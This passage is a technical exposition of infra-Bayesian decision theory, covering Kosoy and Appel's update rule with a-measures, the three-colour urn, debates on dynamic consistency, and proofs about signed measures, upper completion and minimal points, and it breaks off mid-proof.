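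The equation holds for every f, so the agent keeps its whole ranking of the plans that agree outside E. Hanany and Klibanoff proved that no update rule that yields a set of probability distributions can do this. Their result does not apply to the raw update, whose output is not such a set. The raw update depends on the plan only through the payoffs outside E, so, unlike Hanany and Klibanoff's own rules, it also works for bets the agent did not foresee. If someone offers the agent a new bet on E after the observation, the updated set gives that bet the value it would have had in the original plan.

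If the agent learns E and later learns that a narrower event holds, each member's measure loses mass twice and its constant grows twice. The result is the same as if the agent had learned the narrower event directly. If B has only one member, neither the scale nor the constant affects any choice, so Bayesians never needed them.

### The urn again

In the three-colour urn, red has a chance of 1/3, black a chance of q between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the rest. Conditioning each distribution separately on "not yellow" made the agent abandon its plan to bet on black. The raw update turns each distribution into a measure with mass 1/3 on red and q on black, plus a constant, (2/3 − q) times the payoff on yellow. The values are linear in q, so checking q = 0 and q = 2/3 is enough to find every minimum.

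| Payoff on yellow | Black balls in the urn | Scale | Constant | Value of the bet on red | Value of the bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If yellow pays 0, the worst cases are 1/3 for red and 0 for black. If yellow pays 1, they are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black. All four values are the same as before the draw, and the agent follows its plan in both cases. The hedge that pays 0.6 on red and on black prevented any single credal set from supporting both plans. It doesn't disrupt either plan here, because it also keeps its value from before the draw, which is lower than the planned bet's.

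The constant also makes it possible to reproduce the agent's ranking when yellow pays 0.5, which no set of distributions could do. If red pays r and black pays k, a member's value is r/3 + 1/3 + q(k − 0.5). The minimum moves from q = 2/3 to q = 0 as k rises past 0.5, as it did before the draw.

### What the constant costs

An agent with a-measures cannot update first and decide afterwards what it wants, as a Bayesian can, because it needs g to calculate the constants, and g combines what the agent values with what it would have done. Two agents with the same knowledge can therefore end up with different sets, so Kosoy and Appel's approach has a drawback similar to Hanany and Klibanoff's.

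An agent that revises g after an update may be unable to correct its updated set. When an observation rules out several outcomes, each constant combines their contributions into a single total, and the update deletes the measure that would show how much came from each. If the agent then learns that its value of g for one of those outcomes was wrong, it has to go back to the set it started with.

The constant can also determine how much the agent learns. For the coin with a fixed chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.7, an agent that uses separate conditioning still values a bet on heads at 0.4 after 700 heads in a thousand tosses. Suppose the agent instead uses the raw update, and its plan would have paid 1 after every other record of tosses. Each distribution's value then falls short of 1 in proportion to the probability it gave the actual record, so the minimum comes from the distributions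 that predicted the record best. The agent would trade the bet on heads for a sure payment of about 0.7. If its plan would have paid 0 after every other record, all the constants are 0, and the minimum comes from the distribution that predicted the record worst, which gave it a probability about 10⁸⁰ times lower than the best one did. The agent would then accept 0.4 for the bet, as it would under separate conditioning.

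Neither plan is realistic, because an agent that bets on every toss earns different amounts after different records. Still, the calculation shows that keeping the scale is not enough to make an agent learn from the evidence within one set. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* works through the update formula on a concrete example and finds that a single outlying observation can also change an agent's beliefs drastically. This happens when the agent cares a great deal about things that its earlier observations made unlikely.

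In return, the agent stays consistent with its earlier ranking of ways to complete a given plan, but this does not guarantee that the plan is good. In the coin example, if the agent would say "heads" on tails, it does best to say "heads" on heads. If it would say "heads" on heads, the two words tie on tails at 0.25 each, so it has no reason to switch there either. Always saying "heads" is therefore stable under the raw update in both branches, although always saying "tails" is worth twice as much. To find the better plan, the agent has to compare complete plans before the toss.

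### Should the earlier self prevail?

Kosoy and Appel picture the agent's earlier self protesting when the agent becomes indifferent after heads. One commenter on their post did not see why the earlier self was right and the indifferent later self wrong, and strengthened the case by changing one payoff, so that saying "heads" on heads in REVERSE HEADS pays 0.1 instead of 0. Before the toss, matching the coin is now worth 0.3 in the worst case, and always saying "tails" is still worth 0.5. But once the coin has landed heads, saying "heads" pays at least 0.1, while saying "tails" may pay nothing. Under the raw update, the agent still says "tails", though the commenter thought "heads" was plainly the better choice at that point.

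Kosoy replied that the same challenge applies to Bayes' rule. Prior probabilities are subjective, so a Bayesian could also ask why its present beliefs should have any particular relation to its past ones, and some philosophers do ask this. She finds it more useful to ask what happens if the earlier self can enforce its opinions. Anyone who designs an agent, or who wants their successors to act well by their own present standards, needs dynamic consistency, and for a single distribution that leads to Bayes' rule. She also gives a reason from learning theory. There, a learner is judged by how much it loses relative to the best plan, as measured from the starting point, so an algorithm that has to meet this standard should not drift away from that starting point of view.

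The parallel with Bayes' rule is imperfect. An agent that follows Bayes' rule never has to give up anything in the branch it is in for the sake of a branch that did not occur, because its earlier and later rankings agree without reference to the other branch. The infra-Bayesian agent in the commenter's example does have to make such a sacrifice. Kosoy's argument about design is therefore stronger than the analogy. It gives a reason to build an agent that follows the raw update, though that reason may not persuade an agent that has already seen heads.

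Appel answered the commenter by asking about counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Kosoy also described to Filan. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. A policy of paying has an expected gain of $499,950, compared with zero for refusing. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only costs the agent money. Appel asked whether the commenter would pay in a single game, whether repetition would make a difference, and whether someone who heard about the game beforehand would buy a device that forced them to pay.

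Many people would buy the device, and they have some reason to want an agent that doesn't need one. Those who would refuse to pay on heads, and see no mistake in refusing, can reject both the example and the rule. The example is also harder for the theory to represent than the coin in COPY and REVERSE HEADS, because the payoff on tails depends on what the agent does on heads, and a constant fixed before the choice cannot represent that. Kosoy and Appel handle such cases by making the belief a function of the agent's policy, so that paying and refusing have different sets.

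Another commenter accepted the reasoning but doubted that full consistency was worth having. The commenter was interested in agents with limited powers that sometimes have to revise their whole picture of the world irreversibly. The strongest arguments for dynamic consistency describe a person who accepts a series of bets, each attractive when offered, that together guarantee a loss. These arguments apply only if the agent returns to a situation much like the one it started from, which an agent that has changed its whole picture does not do. The commenter also wanted a theory that could describe humans, who are seldom consistent in this sense, and asked for a weaker requirement that would limit the agent's losses from inconsistency.

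Kosoy saw no need for a weaker requirement when the theory already met the stronger one, but she allowed that practical algorithms might use simpler rules. She suspected that in some environments where the agent can always get back from one state to another, it could forget everything except its current state and lose little. Appel was more receptive, and said that a relaxed form of dynamic consistency would be extremely interesting if anyone found one. The commenter then proposed that, because consistency takes computation, an agent should maintain it only when others could exploit its inconsistency. Neither side offered a theorem, so the exchange left open how much an agent loses by updating with less computation.

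Kosoy also limited her argument, because the earlier self sometimes has good reason to trust the later self's reasoning over its own. For example, an agent that learns from running computations may change its beliefs about the outside world in ways that the usual rule does not permit. If the agent counts the results of its computations as observations, the usual rule applies again.

### The rule of 1993

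In 2020, Kosoy and Appel wrote that they had worked out the basic theory before discovering that others had long studied sets of distributions and nonlinear expected values. They claimed two main innovations. The first was attaching extra data to each distribution, which gave them a dynamically consistent update rule. The second was their treatment of environments that an agent acts in, with its links to reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards).

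Kosoy later gave up much of the claim about updating. She wrote that the correct rule was already in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 article. Their agent fixes a payoff function h for outcomes outside E, and if h is the same as g, their rule ranks options exactly as the raw update does. Pires calls the procedure the h-Bayesian update rule and points out that the updated preferences depend on h whenever the agent violates the sure-thing principle. Under this axiom, outcomes on which two options agree should not affect the choice between them. So it was already apparent in 1993 that belief depends on value. Gilboa and Schmeidler used one h for all decisions, but consistency requires the agent to use the payoffs of its own plan.

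Gilboa and Schmeidler described beliefs as rankings of actions and derived each later ranking from the original one, without supplying a new object for the agent to carry forward. A set of a-measures contains everything the agent needs to evaluate its remaining options, and the next update yields another such set. Kosoy claims only that this formulation has some advantages, and now regards the combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory as the main novelty.

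She has also questioned whether the theory needed an update rule at all. She told Filan that an agent with an ordinary credal set can choose its entire policy in advance and follow it without updating. In her later remarks, she said good learning algorithms matter more in practice than a good update rule. The scale and the constant matter most to an agent that cannot choose its entire policy in advance and must work out its choices as observations arrive.

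## Signed measures and the points that can be added for free

Two sets of a-measures can look quite different and still give every payoff function the same worst-case value. The raw update can produce such sets, as the three-colour urn illustrates. When yellow pays 1, the update on "not yellow" leaves one a-measure for each q between 0 and 2/3, with mass 1/3 on red, mass q on black and a constant of 2/3 − q. If red pays r and black pays k, the value of this a-measure is

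r/3 + qk + (2/3 − q) = r/3 + 2/3 − q(1 − k)

The payoff on black is at most 1, so the value never rises as q grows. The minimum is therefore always at q = 2/3, where it is r/3 + 2k/3. This is the expected payoff under a single ordinary distribution with probability 1/3 on red and 2/3 on black. The agent would make the same choices if it discarded the rest of the family. The maximum-likelihood rule selects the same distribution, because for the urn it amounts to setting the payoff on yellow to 1.

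Two sets of pairs represent the same belief if every payoff function has the same worst-case value under both. Diffractor and Vanessa call such sets "secretly equivalent" in their introduction, and they wanted a theory that merges them. This requires a standard form for all the sets that behave alike, and a proof that sets with different standard forms behave differently. For credal sets, the closed convex hull meets both requirements. It is not enough for a-measures, because the urn's family and the single distribution are both already closed and convex, so taking the hull would not merge them.

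Kosoy and Appel solve this by adding every free pair to each set, where a pair is free if adding it changes none of the set's worst-case values. Two sets that represent the same belief have the same free pairs, so adding them all turns both sets into the same larger set. The next step is to identify the free pairs.

In the urn example, the a-measure for q = 0 has masses 1/3 and 0 and a constant of 2/3, and the distribution that determines every value has masses 1/3 and 2/3 and a constant of 0. Going from the distribution to the a-measure means adding −2/3 to the mass on black and 2/3 to the constant, so describing this step requires negative mass.

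### Negative mass and the constant that covers it

A finite signed measure is the difference between two finite measures, so it can assign negative numbers to outcomes. Every signed measure m splits in exactly one way into a positive part and a negative part that do not overlap. The negative mass of m is the size of the negative part, stated as a positive number. For example, a signed measure with 0.5 on heads and −0.2 on tails has a negative mass of 0.2. It gives a payoff function f the value 0.5 × f(heads) − 0.2 × f(tails).

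An sa-measure, short for signed affine measure, is a pair (m, b) in which m is a finite signed measure and b is a constant at least as large as the negative mass of m. As before, the pair gives f the value m(f) + b. For the signed measure above, b must be at least 0.2. Every a-measure is also an sa-measure, because its measure has no negative mass and its constant is at least 0.

Kosoy and Appel write this condition as b + m⁻(1) ≥ 0, which is easy to misread. They write m as m⁺ + m⁻, where m⁻ is itself negative, so their m⁻(1) is minus the amount of negative mass. Most textbooks instead write m as m⁺ − m⁻ and treat both parts as ordinary measures, so m⁻(1) is a positive number. Under that convention, the condition would impose almost no restriction. When a reader said they were confused, Appel agreed that he should probably switch to the usual signs, but he said the proof pages were extremely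 slow to edit.

The constant has to cover the negative mass because a pair (m, b) is an sa-measure exactly when m(f) + b is at least 0 for every payoff function f.

Let N be the size of the negative mass of m. A payoff function f takes values between 0 and 1, so the positive part of m contributes at least 0 to m(f) and the negative part contributes at least −N. Hence m(f) + b is at least b − N, which is not negative if (m, b) is an sa-measure.

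Conversely, suppose b is smaller than N. With finitely many outcomes, let f equal 1 wherever m is negative and 0 everywhere else. Then m(f) = −N, and the pair gives f the value b − N, which is below 0. With infinitely many outcomes, this f may not be continuous, but continuous payoff functions can bring m(f) arbitrarily close to −N, so the pair gives some of them a negative value.

Negative mass is possible only because payoffs have an upper limit. If f could equal 2 on tails, the signed measure above with a constant of 0.2 would give it a value of −0.2. If payoffs had no upper limit, no constant would be large enough for every f.

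### The four edges of the cone

With only two outcomes, one can write a pair as three numbers: the mass on heads, the mass on tails and the constant. The value of (h, t, b) is then h × f(heads) + t × f(tails) + b. Because this is linear in both payoffs, its minimum occurs where each payoff is either 0 or 1. The pair is therefore an sa-measure exactly when four numbers are all at least 0:

- b, the value if both outcomes pay 0
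- h + b, the value if only heads pays 1
- t + b, the value if only tails pays 1
- h + t + b, the value if both pay 1

In three-dimensional space, each of these conditions restricts points to one side of a plane through the origin. Together they define a cone, which here means a set that contains all sums and nonnegative multiples of its members. The cone has four flat faces, which meet in four edges.

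| Edge | Value it gives f | Why the value is never negative |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | f(heads) | heads pays at least 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | f(tails) | tails pays at least 0 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 1 − f(heads) | heads pays at most 1 |
| (0, −1, 1) | 1 − f(tails) | tails pays at most 1 |

Each edge corresponds to one of the bounds on f, and every sa-measure is a sum of nonnegative multiples of the four edges. For example, the pair with mass 0.5 on heads, −0.2 on tails and a constant of 0.3 is 0.5 × (1, 0, 0) plus 0.2 × (0, −1, 1), with a constant of 0.1 left over. The leftover is 0.1 × (0, 0, 1), and (0, 0, 1) is the sum of the edges (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 1).

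The a-measures form a narrower cone inside the cone of sa-measures. The narrower cone's edges are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The last of these, which gives a payoff of 1 whatever happens, lies in the interior of the wider cone. With n outcomes, the cone of sa-measures has 2n edges, because each outcome's payoff has a lower and an upper bound.

### Upper completion

Let M be a pair in a set B, and let S be any sa-measure. The pair M + S gives every payoff function the value that M gives it plus the value that S gives it. The value from S is never negative, so adding M + S to B cannot lower the minimum for any payoff function. The upper completion of B is the set of all sums M + S, where M is in B and S is an sa-measure. It contains B, because the pair with no mass and a constant of 0 is an sa-measure. Every payoff function therefore has the same worst-case value under B and under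 its upper completion.

If an addition takes mass away from some outcomes, the constant must rise by at least the total amount removed. Adding mass doesn't require raising the constant, though the constant can always be raised further. The table starts from a fair coin, (0.5, 0.5, 0), and tests five pairs.

| Pair | Change from the fair coin | Free to add? | Is the change an a-measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
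| (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) | (0, 0, 0.1) | yes | yes |
| (0.6, 0.5, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0) | yes | yes |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | (−0.3, 0, 0.3) | yes | no |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0.3) | (−0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | yes | no |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.2) | (−0.3, 0, 0.2) | no | no |

The pair in the last row has 0.3 less mass on heads and only 0.2 more in the constant term. It lowers the value of a bet on heads from 0.5 to 0.4, so adding it would change the belief.

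Upper completion keeps a convex set convex, since the sum of two convex sets is convex. Showing that the result is closed takes more work, because the sum of two closed sets may not be closed. For example, the region of the plane on or above the curve y = 1/x, for positive x, is closed, and so is the horizontal axis. Their sum is the set of points strictly above the axis, which is not closed because it leaves out the axis.

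Kosoy and Appel show that this cannot happen with sa-measures. Suppose a sequence of sums M + S approaches a limit. The constants of M and S are nonnegative and their total stays bounded, so each constant stays bounded. The negative masses cannot exceed the constants, so they stay bounded too, and therefore so do the positive masses. If the space of outcomes is compact, as the space of infinite bit sequences is, then M and S both converge along some subsequence, and their limits add up to the limit of the sums.

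These additions are free only for an agent that cares about the worst case alone. One reader of the 2020 mathematics suggested also studying other rules, such as Leonid Hurwicz's, which gives some weight to the best case. Consider an agent that is certain of heads, so that its set contains only (1, 0, 0). A bet on tails is worth 0 in both the best and the worst case. Adding (0, 0, 1) leaves the worst case at 0 but raises the best case to 1, so an agent that follows Hurwicz's rule would now value the bet above 0. In the full upper completion the constants have no upper limit, so the best case has none either. A theory based on Hurwicz's rule would need a different standard form.

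### Why a-measures are not enough

Kosoy and Appel later restrict attention to sets in which only a-measures affect the worst-case values. One reader asked why they use signed measures instead of working with a-measures from the start.

The agent that is certain of heads can add the pair (0, 0, 1) to its set for free, because that pair gives every payoff function the value 1, while (1, 0, 0) gives f(heads), which is at most 1. Both pairs are a-measures, but adding an a-measure to (1, 0, 0) can't reduce its mass on heads, so it can't produce (0, 0, 1). Getting from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1) requires adding (−1, 0, 1), which is one of the edges that only the wider cone has. If the agent added only a-measures to the points already in its set, it would therefore miss some a-measures that are free.

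As a result, sets that represent the same belief would keep different standard forms. The set containing only (1, 0, 0) and the set of all averages of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) assign the same worst-case values, but the second would remain larger. The same would happen to the urn's family and the single distribution that can replace it. Appel's answer to the reader was essentially that signed measures give a clean way to say that every point that can be added has been added.

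Upper completion also adds pairs with negative mass. For example, adding (−1, 0, 1) twice to (1, 0, 0) gives (−1, 0, 2). No raw update of a set of a-measures yields such a pair. It also never determines a minimum on its own, because it gives f the value 2 − f(heads), which is at least 1, while (1, 0, 0) gives f(heads), which is at most 1. Kosoy and Appel compare negative measures to the negative probabilities of quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps and vanish from the results. Anyone who dislikes negative measures can complete the set and then keep only its a-measures, as Kosoy and Appel do in later parts of the sequence. This gives up a simple correspondence between a completed set and its worst-case values, and that correspondence depends on two further results.

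### Every test is a payoff function

The definition of an sa-measure requires that m(f) + b never be negative for any payoff function f. If some test that did not come from a payoff function were also never negative on the sa-measures, it might distinguish between sets that every bet treats alike, and a comparison of the completed sets would then be too fine.

Kosoy and Appel prove that there are none. A positive functional is a continuous linear function φ that assigns a number to every pair of a signed measure and a constant, and that is never negative on an sa-measure. Their theorem states that every positive functional has the form

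φ(m, b) = c × (m(f) + b)

for some number c of at least 0 and some payoff function f. Apart from the factor c, which affects no comparison, the only tests are bets with payoffs between 0 and 1.

The proof recovers c and f by applying φ to a few simple pairs. Let c be φ(0, 1), the number that φ assigns to the pair with no mass and a constant of 1. This pair is an sa-measure, so c is at least 0. Write δx for the measure that puts mass 1 on the outcome x and nothing elsewhere. If c is positive, define

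f(x) = φ(δx, 0) / c

The pair (δx, 0) is an sa-measure, so f(x) is at least 0. The pair (−δx, 1) is also an sa-measure, because its constant of 1 covers its negative mass of 1. By linearity, φ assigns it c − c × f(x), which cannot be negative, so f(x) is at most 1. In the two-outcome case, these pairs are the four edges, and each gives one of the four bounds on f.

If c is 0, the same two pairs show that φ(δx, 0) and −φ(δx, 0) are both at least 0, so φ(δx, 0) is 0 for every x. Then φ is 0 everywhere, and the formula holds.

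With finitely many outcomes this completes the proof, because every pair is a combination of the δx and the constant. With infinitely many outcomes, the proof also needs the continuity of φ, which depends on what it means for measures to converge. Kosoy and Appel use the weak topology, in which measures approach a limit if the value of every continuous function under them approaches its value under the limit. For example, the measures concentrated on 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on approach the measure concentrated on 1. Since φ is continuous, f(0.9), f(0.99) and so on must approach f(1), and the same reasoning at every other point shows that f is continuous. Finite combinations of the δx come arbitrarily close to any signed measure in this topology, so by continuity the formula extends to all pairs.

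The total variation distance is stricter and compares the probabilities of all events at once. Under it, the measures on 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 never get closer to the measure on 1, and some positive functionals would match no continuous payoff function. The weak topology also suits an agent that learns over time. Two processes are close in this topology if they behave alike for a very long time before diverging, which is usually all that an agent with limited hypotheses can hope to establish.

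### Upper completion misses nothing

Upper completion might still miss some free pairs, because a free pair might not have the form M + S. For instance, a pair might never fall below the minimum because, for each payoff function, some member of the set lies below it, even though no single member lies below it for all payoff functions.

This does happen if the set isn't convex. Take the set that contains only (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so that either heads is certain or tails is certain, and the agent has no probabilities for which. The pair (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) is free to add because it gives f the value 0.3 × f(heads) + 0.3 × f(tails) + 0.4, which is never below the smaller of the two payoffs. But moving to it from either member means giving up 0.7 of mass for a constant of only 0.4. The pair is still free because it can be reached from the average of the two members, (0.5, 0.5, 0). That move gives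 up 0.2 on heads and 0.2 on tails, which a constant of 0.4 covers exactly.

Kosoy and Appel prove that if B is nonempty, closed and convex (so it already contains all averages of its points), its upper completion contains every pair that can be added without changing E_B. For any pair M outside the upper completion, the proof finds a payoff function f whose value under M is below E_B(f), so adding M would lower E_B(f).

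The upper completion is closed and convex, and M lies outside it. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there is a continuous linear function φ whose value at M is below all its values on the upper completion by at least some fixed positive amount. This φ cannot be negative on any sa-measure S. If it were, we could add ever larger multiples of S to a member of B, staying in the upper completion, until φ fell below its value at M. So φ is a positive functional, and the previous theorem gives it the form c × (m(f) + b). The factor c is not 0, because φ takes different values at M and on the upper completion. Dividing by c shows that M gives the payoff function f a smaller value than any member of B does, again by at least a fixed amount. Adding M to B would therefore lower the worst-case value of f.

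With two outcomes, the separating plane is simple to construct geometrically. A reader who posted solutions to Appel's problem sheet *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (2022) began from x, the point of the set nearest to M. The plane passes through x at right angles to the line from x to M. If some member w of the set lay on M's side of the plane, the set would contain the whole segment from x to w, because it is convex, and points on that segment close to x would be nearer to M than x is. So the whole set lies on the plane or beyond it.

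If the agent is certain of heads and M is (0, 0, 0.9), the nearest point of the upper completion is (0.05, 0, 0.95). The step from M to that point is (0.05, 0, 0.05). Dividing the step by its last entry gives (1, 0, 1), whose first two entries are the payoff function: 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The agent values this bet at 1, but M gives it only 0.9. With infinitely many outcomes there may be no nearest point, so Kosoy and Appel use the Hahn–Banach theorem, a general separation theorem from functional analysis.

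By this result, two closed convex sets represent the same belief exactly when their upper completions are equal. If the upper completions differ, one contains a pair that the other lacks, and the proof gives a payoff function whose worst-case values under the two sets differ. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's uniqueness result for credal sets, two closed convex sets of distributions represent the same belief exactly when the sets themselves are equal, so no upper completion is needed.

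It also makes it possible to reconstruct a completed set from its worst-case values alone, since the set consists of all pairs (m, b) with m(f) + b ≥ E_B(f) for every payoff function f. In other words, a signed measure m belongs to the set together with every constant that satisfies

b ≥ the largest value of E_B(f) − m(f) over all payoff functions f

The coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7, so a bet on tails has a worst-case value of 0.3. A measure with 0.8 on heads and 0.1 on tails gives that bet only 0.1, so its constant must be at least 0.2. No other payoff function requires a larger constant, because 0.2 is enough to reach the measure from the distribution that gives heads a chance of 0.7. Kosoy and Appel call this correspondence between sets and worst-case values Legendre–Fenchel duality, after a standard construction in convex analysis. Discarding the pairs with negative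 mass gives up this simple correspondence. They think it likely that other authors had already proved these basic results in a more general form.

### Payoffs without an upper limit

The set of free pairs depends on which bets are possible. If payoffs may be any nonnegative number, the edges (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1) are no longer free, because 1 − f(heads) is negative when heads pays more than 1, and likewise for tails. The pairs whose values are never negative are then exactly the a-measures, so the upper completion should add every a-measure to every member. A version of the two theorems holds with this smaller cone. If payoffs may also be negative, without any lower limit, only increasing the constant is free.

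In this setting, more sets count as different beliefs, and the urn's family no longer reduces to a single distribution. Suppose that yellow pays 1 and that the agent, after learning that the ball is not yellow, is offered a bet that pays 2 on black and nothing on red. The a-measure for q gives this bet the value 2q + 2/3 − q, or 2/3 + q. The minimum over q is 2/3, at q = 0, while the single distribution gives 4/3.

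Appel recalled that he and Kosoy changed their minds about three times over which cone to add, as new results favoured one and then the other. In 2020 they settled on payoffs between 0 and 1, chiefly because of normalization, which requires a belief to give the constant payoff 0 a worst-case value of 0 and the constant payoff 1 a worst-case value of 1. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, these are the worst and best possible payoff functions, so normalization fixes both ends of the scale. Without an upper limit, there is no reason to normalize at 1 rather than 10, and the choice makes a difference. Take the set containing a distribution μ with constant 0, the a-measure with scale 0.5 and constant 0.5 for the same μ, and their averages. It gives the constant payoff 1 a worst-case value of 1, but it gives the constant payoff 10 only 5.5.

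They had a candidate for another normalization in the unbounded case, but Appel remembered concluding that it failed for beliefs that depend on the agent's policy, which the theory needs for problems such as counterfactual mugging. He also reported that the bounded version worked better for a logic they were developing on top of these sets. He made both points from memory in a reply to a reader and gave no proof. He added that they had not yet worked out how normalization would work with the smaller cone.

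The bound causes a problem for an agent that meets a larger payoff than it planned for. If the agent at the urn has replaced its family with the single distribution, it will value the offer of 2 on black at 4/3, twice what its original plan implies. If it has stored the upper completion instead, it will value the offer at minus infinity, because the set contains pairs with any multiple of (−1, 1) added to the mass on black and the constant, and each added (−1, 1) lowers the offer's value by 1. To avoid both results, the agent has to determine, before its first update, the largest payoff it could ever receive, and rescale every payoff so that this one equals 1.

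## Minimal points, which decide the values of a set

Upper completion makes a set as large as it can be without changing any worst-case value. Discarding every point that completion would put back leaves the set's minimal points.

For two pairs M′ and M, say that M′ lies below M if M − M′ is an sa-measure, in which case M′ never gives a payoff function a higher value than M does. A minimal point of a set B is a member of B with no other member below it. Upper completion adds only points of the form M + S, where M is in the original set and S is a nonzero sa-measure. Each of these has M below it, so none is minimal.

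### Finding them by hand

With two outcomes, a pair M′ lies below a pair M exactly when its value is no larger than M's in each of four cases: both outcomes pay 0, only heads pays 1, only tails pays 1, and both pay 1.

The example set consists of all weighted averages of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.1). The entries are again the mass on heads, the mass on tails and the constant. The table lists these four corners and one average of them.

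| Pair | Both pay 0 | Only heads pays 1 | Only tails pays 1 | Both pay 1 | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | no |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | yes |

The pair (0, 0, 1) is not minimal, because (1, 0, 0) lies below it. The pair (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) is not minimal either, because (0.5, 0.5, 0), the average of the corners (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), lies below it. None of the other three corners lies below this pair, so comparing only the corners would not have shown that it isn't minimal.

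If an average of the four corners gives weight to (0, 0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), replacing the first by (1, 0, 0) and the second by (0.5, 0.5, 0) gives a different member below the original. The minimal points must therefore lie on the segment between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Every point on the segment is minimal because it has constant 0, so any member below it also has constant 0 and can differ from it only by having less mass. But all members with constant 0 lie on the segment and so have total mass 1.

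The set therefore gives f the lower of f(heads) and f(tails), which represents the belief of an agent who knows nothing about the coin. The two ends of the segment are enough to give these values, so some minimal points can be left out even though no other single member could replace them.

In a credal set every member is minimal, by the same reasoning about constants and total mass. An update can change this. In the urn example, once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, its pairs have mass 1/3 on red, mass q on black and a constant of (2/3 − q) × y, where y is what yellow would have paid. If y is 1, only the pair with q = 2/3 is minimal, and if y is 0, only the pair with q = 0 is. If y is strictly between 0 and 1, every pair is minimal, because moving to a pair with d less mass on black raises the constant by only y × d, which is less than d, and moving the other way lowers the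 constant. This fits the agent's behaviour, since its worst case switches from many black balls to few when black's payoff rises above y. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the switch can happen only if y is strictly between 0 and 1.

### Every point lies above a minimal one

Kosoy and Appel prove in Theorem 2 that every member of a nonempty closed set of sa-measures is a minimal point or has one below it. A set that is not closed may have no minimal points. For example, the pairs (0, 0, b) with b greater than 0.5 have none, because each has another with a smaller constant below it.

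The proof first shows that the members of B at or below a given M form a compact set. This follows from the same bounds used to prove that upper completions are closed, since if M = M′ + S, the constant and positive mass of M bound those of M′ and S.

Next, consider a chain, a collection of members in which one of any two lies below the other. For each member of the chain, the points of B at or below it form a compact set. Any finite number of these sets share a point, namely the lowest of the chain members they came from. By compactness, all the sets then share a point, which lies at or below every member of the chain. By Zorn's lemma, if every chain in an ordered set has such a lower bound, every member of the set has a minimal member at or below it.

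Zorn's lemma is equivalent to the axiom of choice, and Kosoy and Appel thought the full axiom might be avoidable. It can be avoided by using a sure payment of 1/2, which has a positive value under every nonzero sa-measure. An sa-measure with positive mass P and negative mass N has a constant of at least N, so the payment's value is at least (P + N)/2. This is positive unless the measure is zero, in which case the value is the constant itself. A sure payment of 0 or 1 would not work, since payment 0 has value 0 under (1, 0, 0) and payment 1 has value 0 under (−1, 0, 1). The members of B at or below M form a compact set, so one of them gives the sure 1/2 the lowest value. Any other member of B below that one would also lie below M and give the payment a strictly lower value, which is impossible, so that one is minimal.

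Every payoff function has the same worst-case value over B as over the minimal points of B alone (Proposition 3), because each member of B is a minimal point plus an sa-measure, and adding an sa-measure never lowers the value. If B is convex, upper completion neither adds nor removes minimal points (Proposition 4). It adds none because every new point has a point of B below it. It removes none because, if a new point M′ + S lay below a minimal point of B, then M′, which is in B, would also lie below it. The minimal points alone have the same upper completion as B.

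An agent that keeps only the minimal points can recover its belief, but these points do not always form a convex set, so the agent no longer has a set of the standard form.

### Different minimal points, different beliefs

Two closed convex sets with the same minimal points give every payoff function the same worst-case value (Proposition 3). Conversely, if two nonempty closed convex sets have different minimal points, some payoff function has different worst-case values under them (Theorem 3).

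Upper completion does not change a set's minimal points, so sets with different minimal points have different upper completions. Closed convex sets with different upper completions always have different values on some payoff function.

For example, if the last corner of the set above changes from (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), it gives a sure payment of 1 the value 0.9. Every other member gives that payment a higher value, so the new corner is minimal. The agent's worst-case value for the payment drops from 1 to 0.9.

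The theorem fails without convexity. The set that contains only (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) gives every payoff function the same value as the segment between those points, but the set has two minimal points and the segment has infinitely many.

### Positivity

The definitions so far allow a minimal point to contain negative mass, with odd results. Take the set that contains only (−0.5, 1, 0.5), together with its upper completion. The pair is an sa-measure, because its constant of 0.5 covers its negative mass of 0.5, and it is the only minimal point. It gives f the value

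−0.5 × f(heads) + f(tails) + 0.5

A prize of 1 on tails alone is worth 1.5, but adding a prize of 1 on heads lowers the value to 1. A prize of 1 on heads alone is worth 0, while no prize is worth 0.5. The agent would pay to have its prize on heads removed, and it would pay more for a bet on tails than the bet can return.

Kosoy and Appel exclude such beliefs by requiring every minimal point to be an a-measure, a condition they call positivity of the minimal points. It ensures that if one payoff function is at least as large as another on every outcome, its worst-case value is at least as large too, because the inequality holds for the values under every a-measure and taking the minimum preserves it.

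The condition is also no stronger than it has to be. Suppose that B is closed, convex and upper complete, and that better payoffs never score worse under it. Let (m, b) be a member with negative mass N greater than 0. Delete the negative part of m and subtract N from the constant. The result is an a-measure, since b is at least N, and it lies below (m, b), because the step back up takes away N of mass and adds N to the constant. It remains to show that the new pair is in B. For any payoff function f, let f′ pay 1 wherever m is negative and the same as f everywhere else. Then

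E_B(f) ≤ E_B(f′) ≤ m(f′) + b

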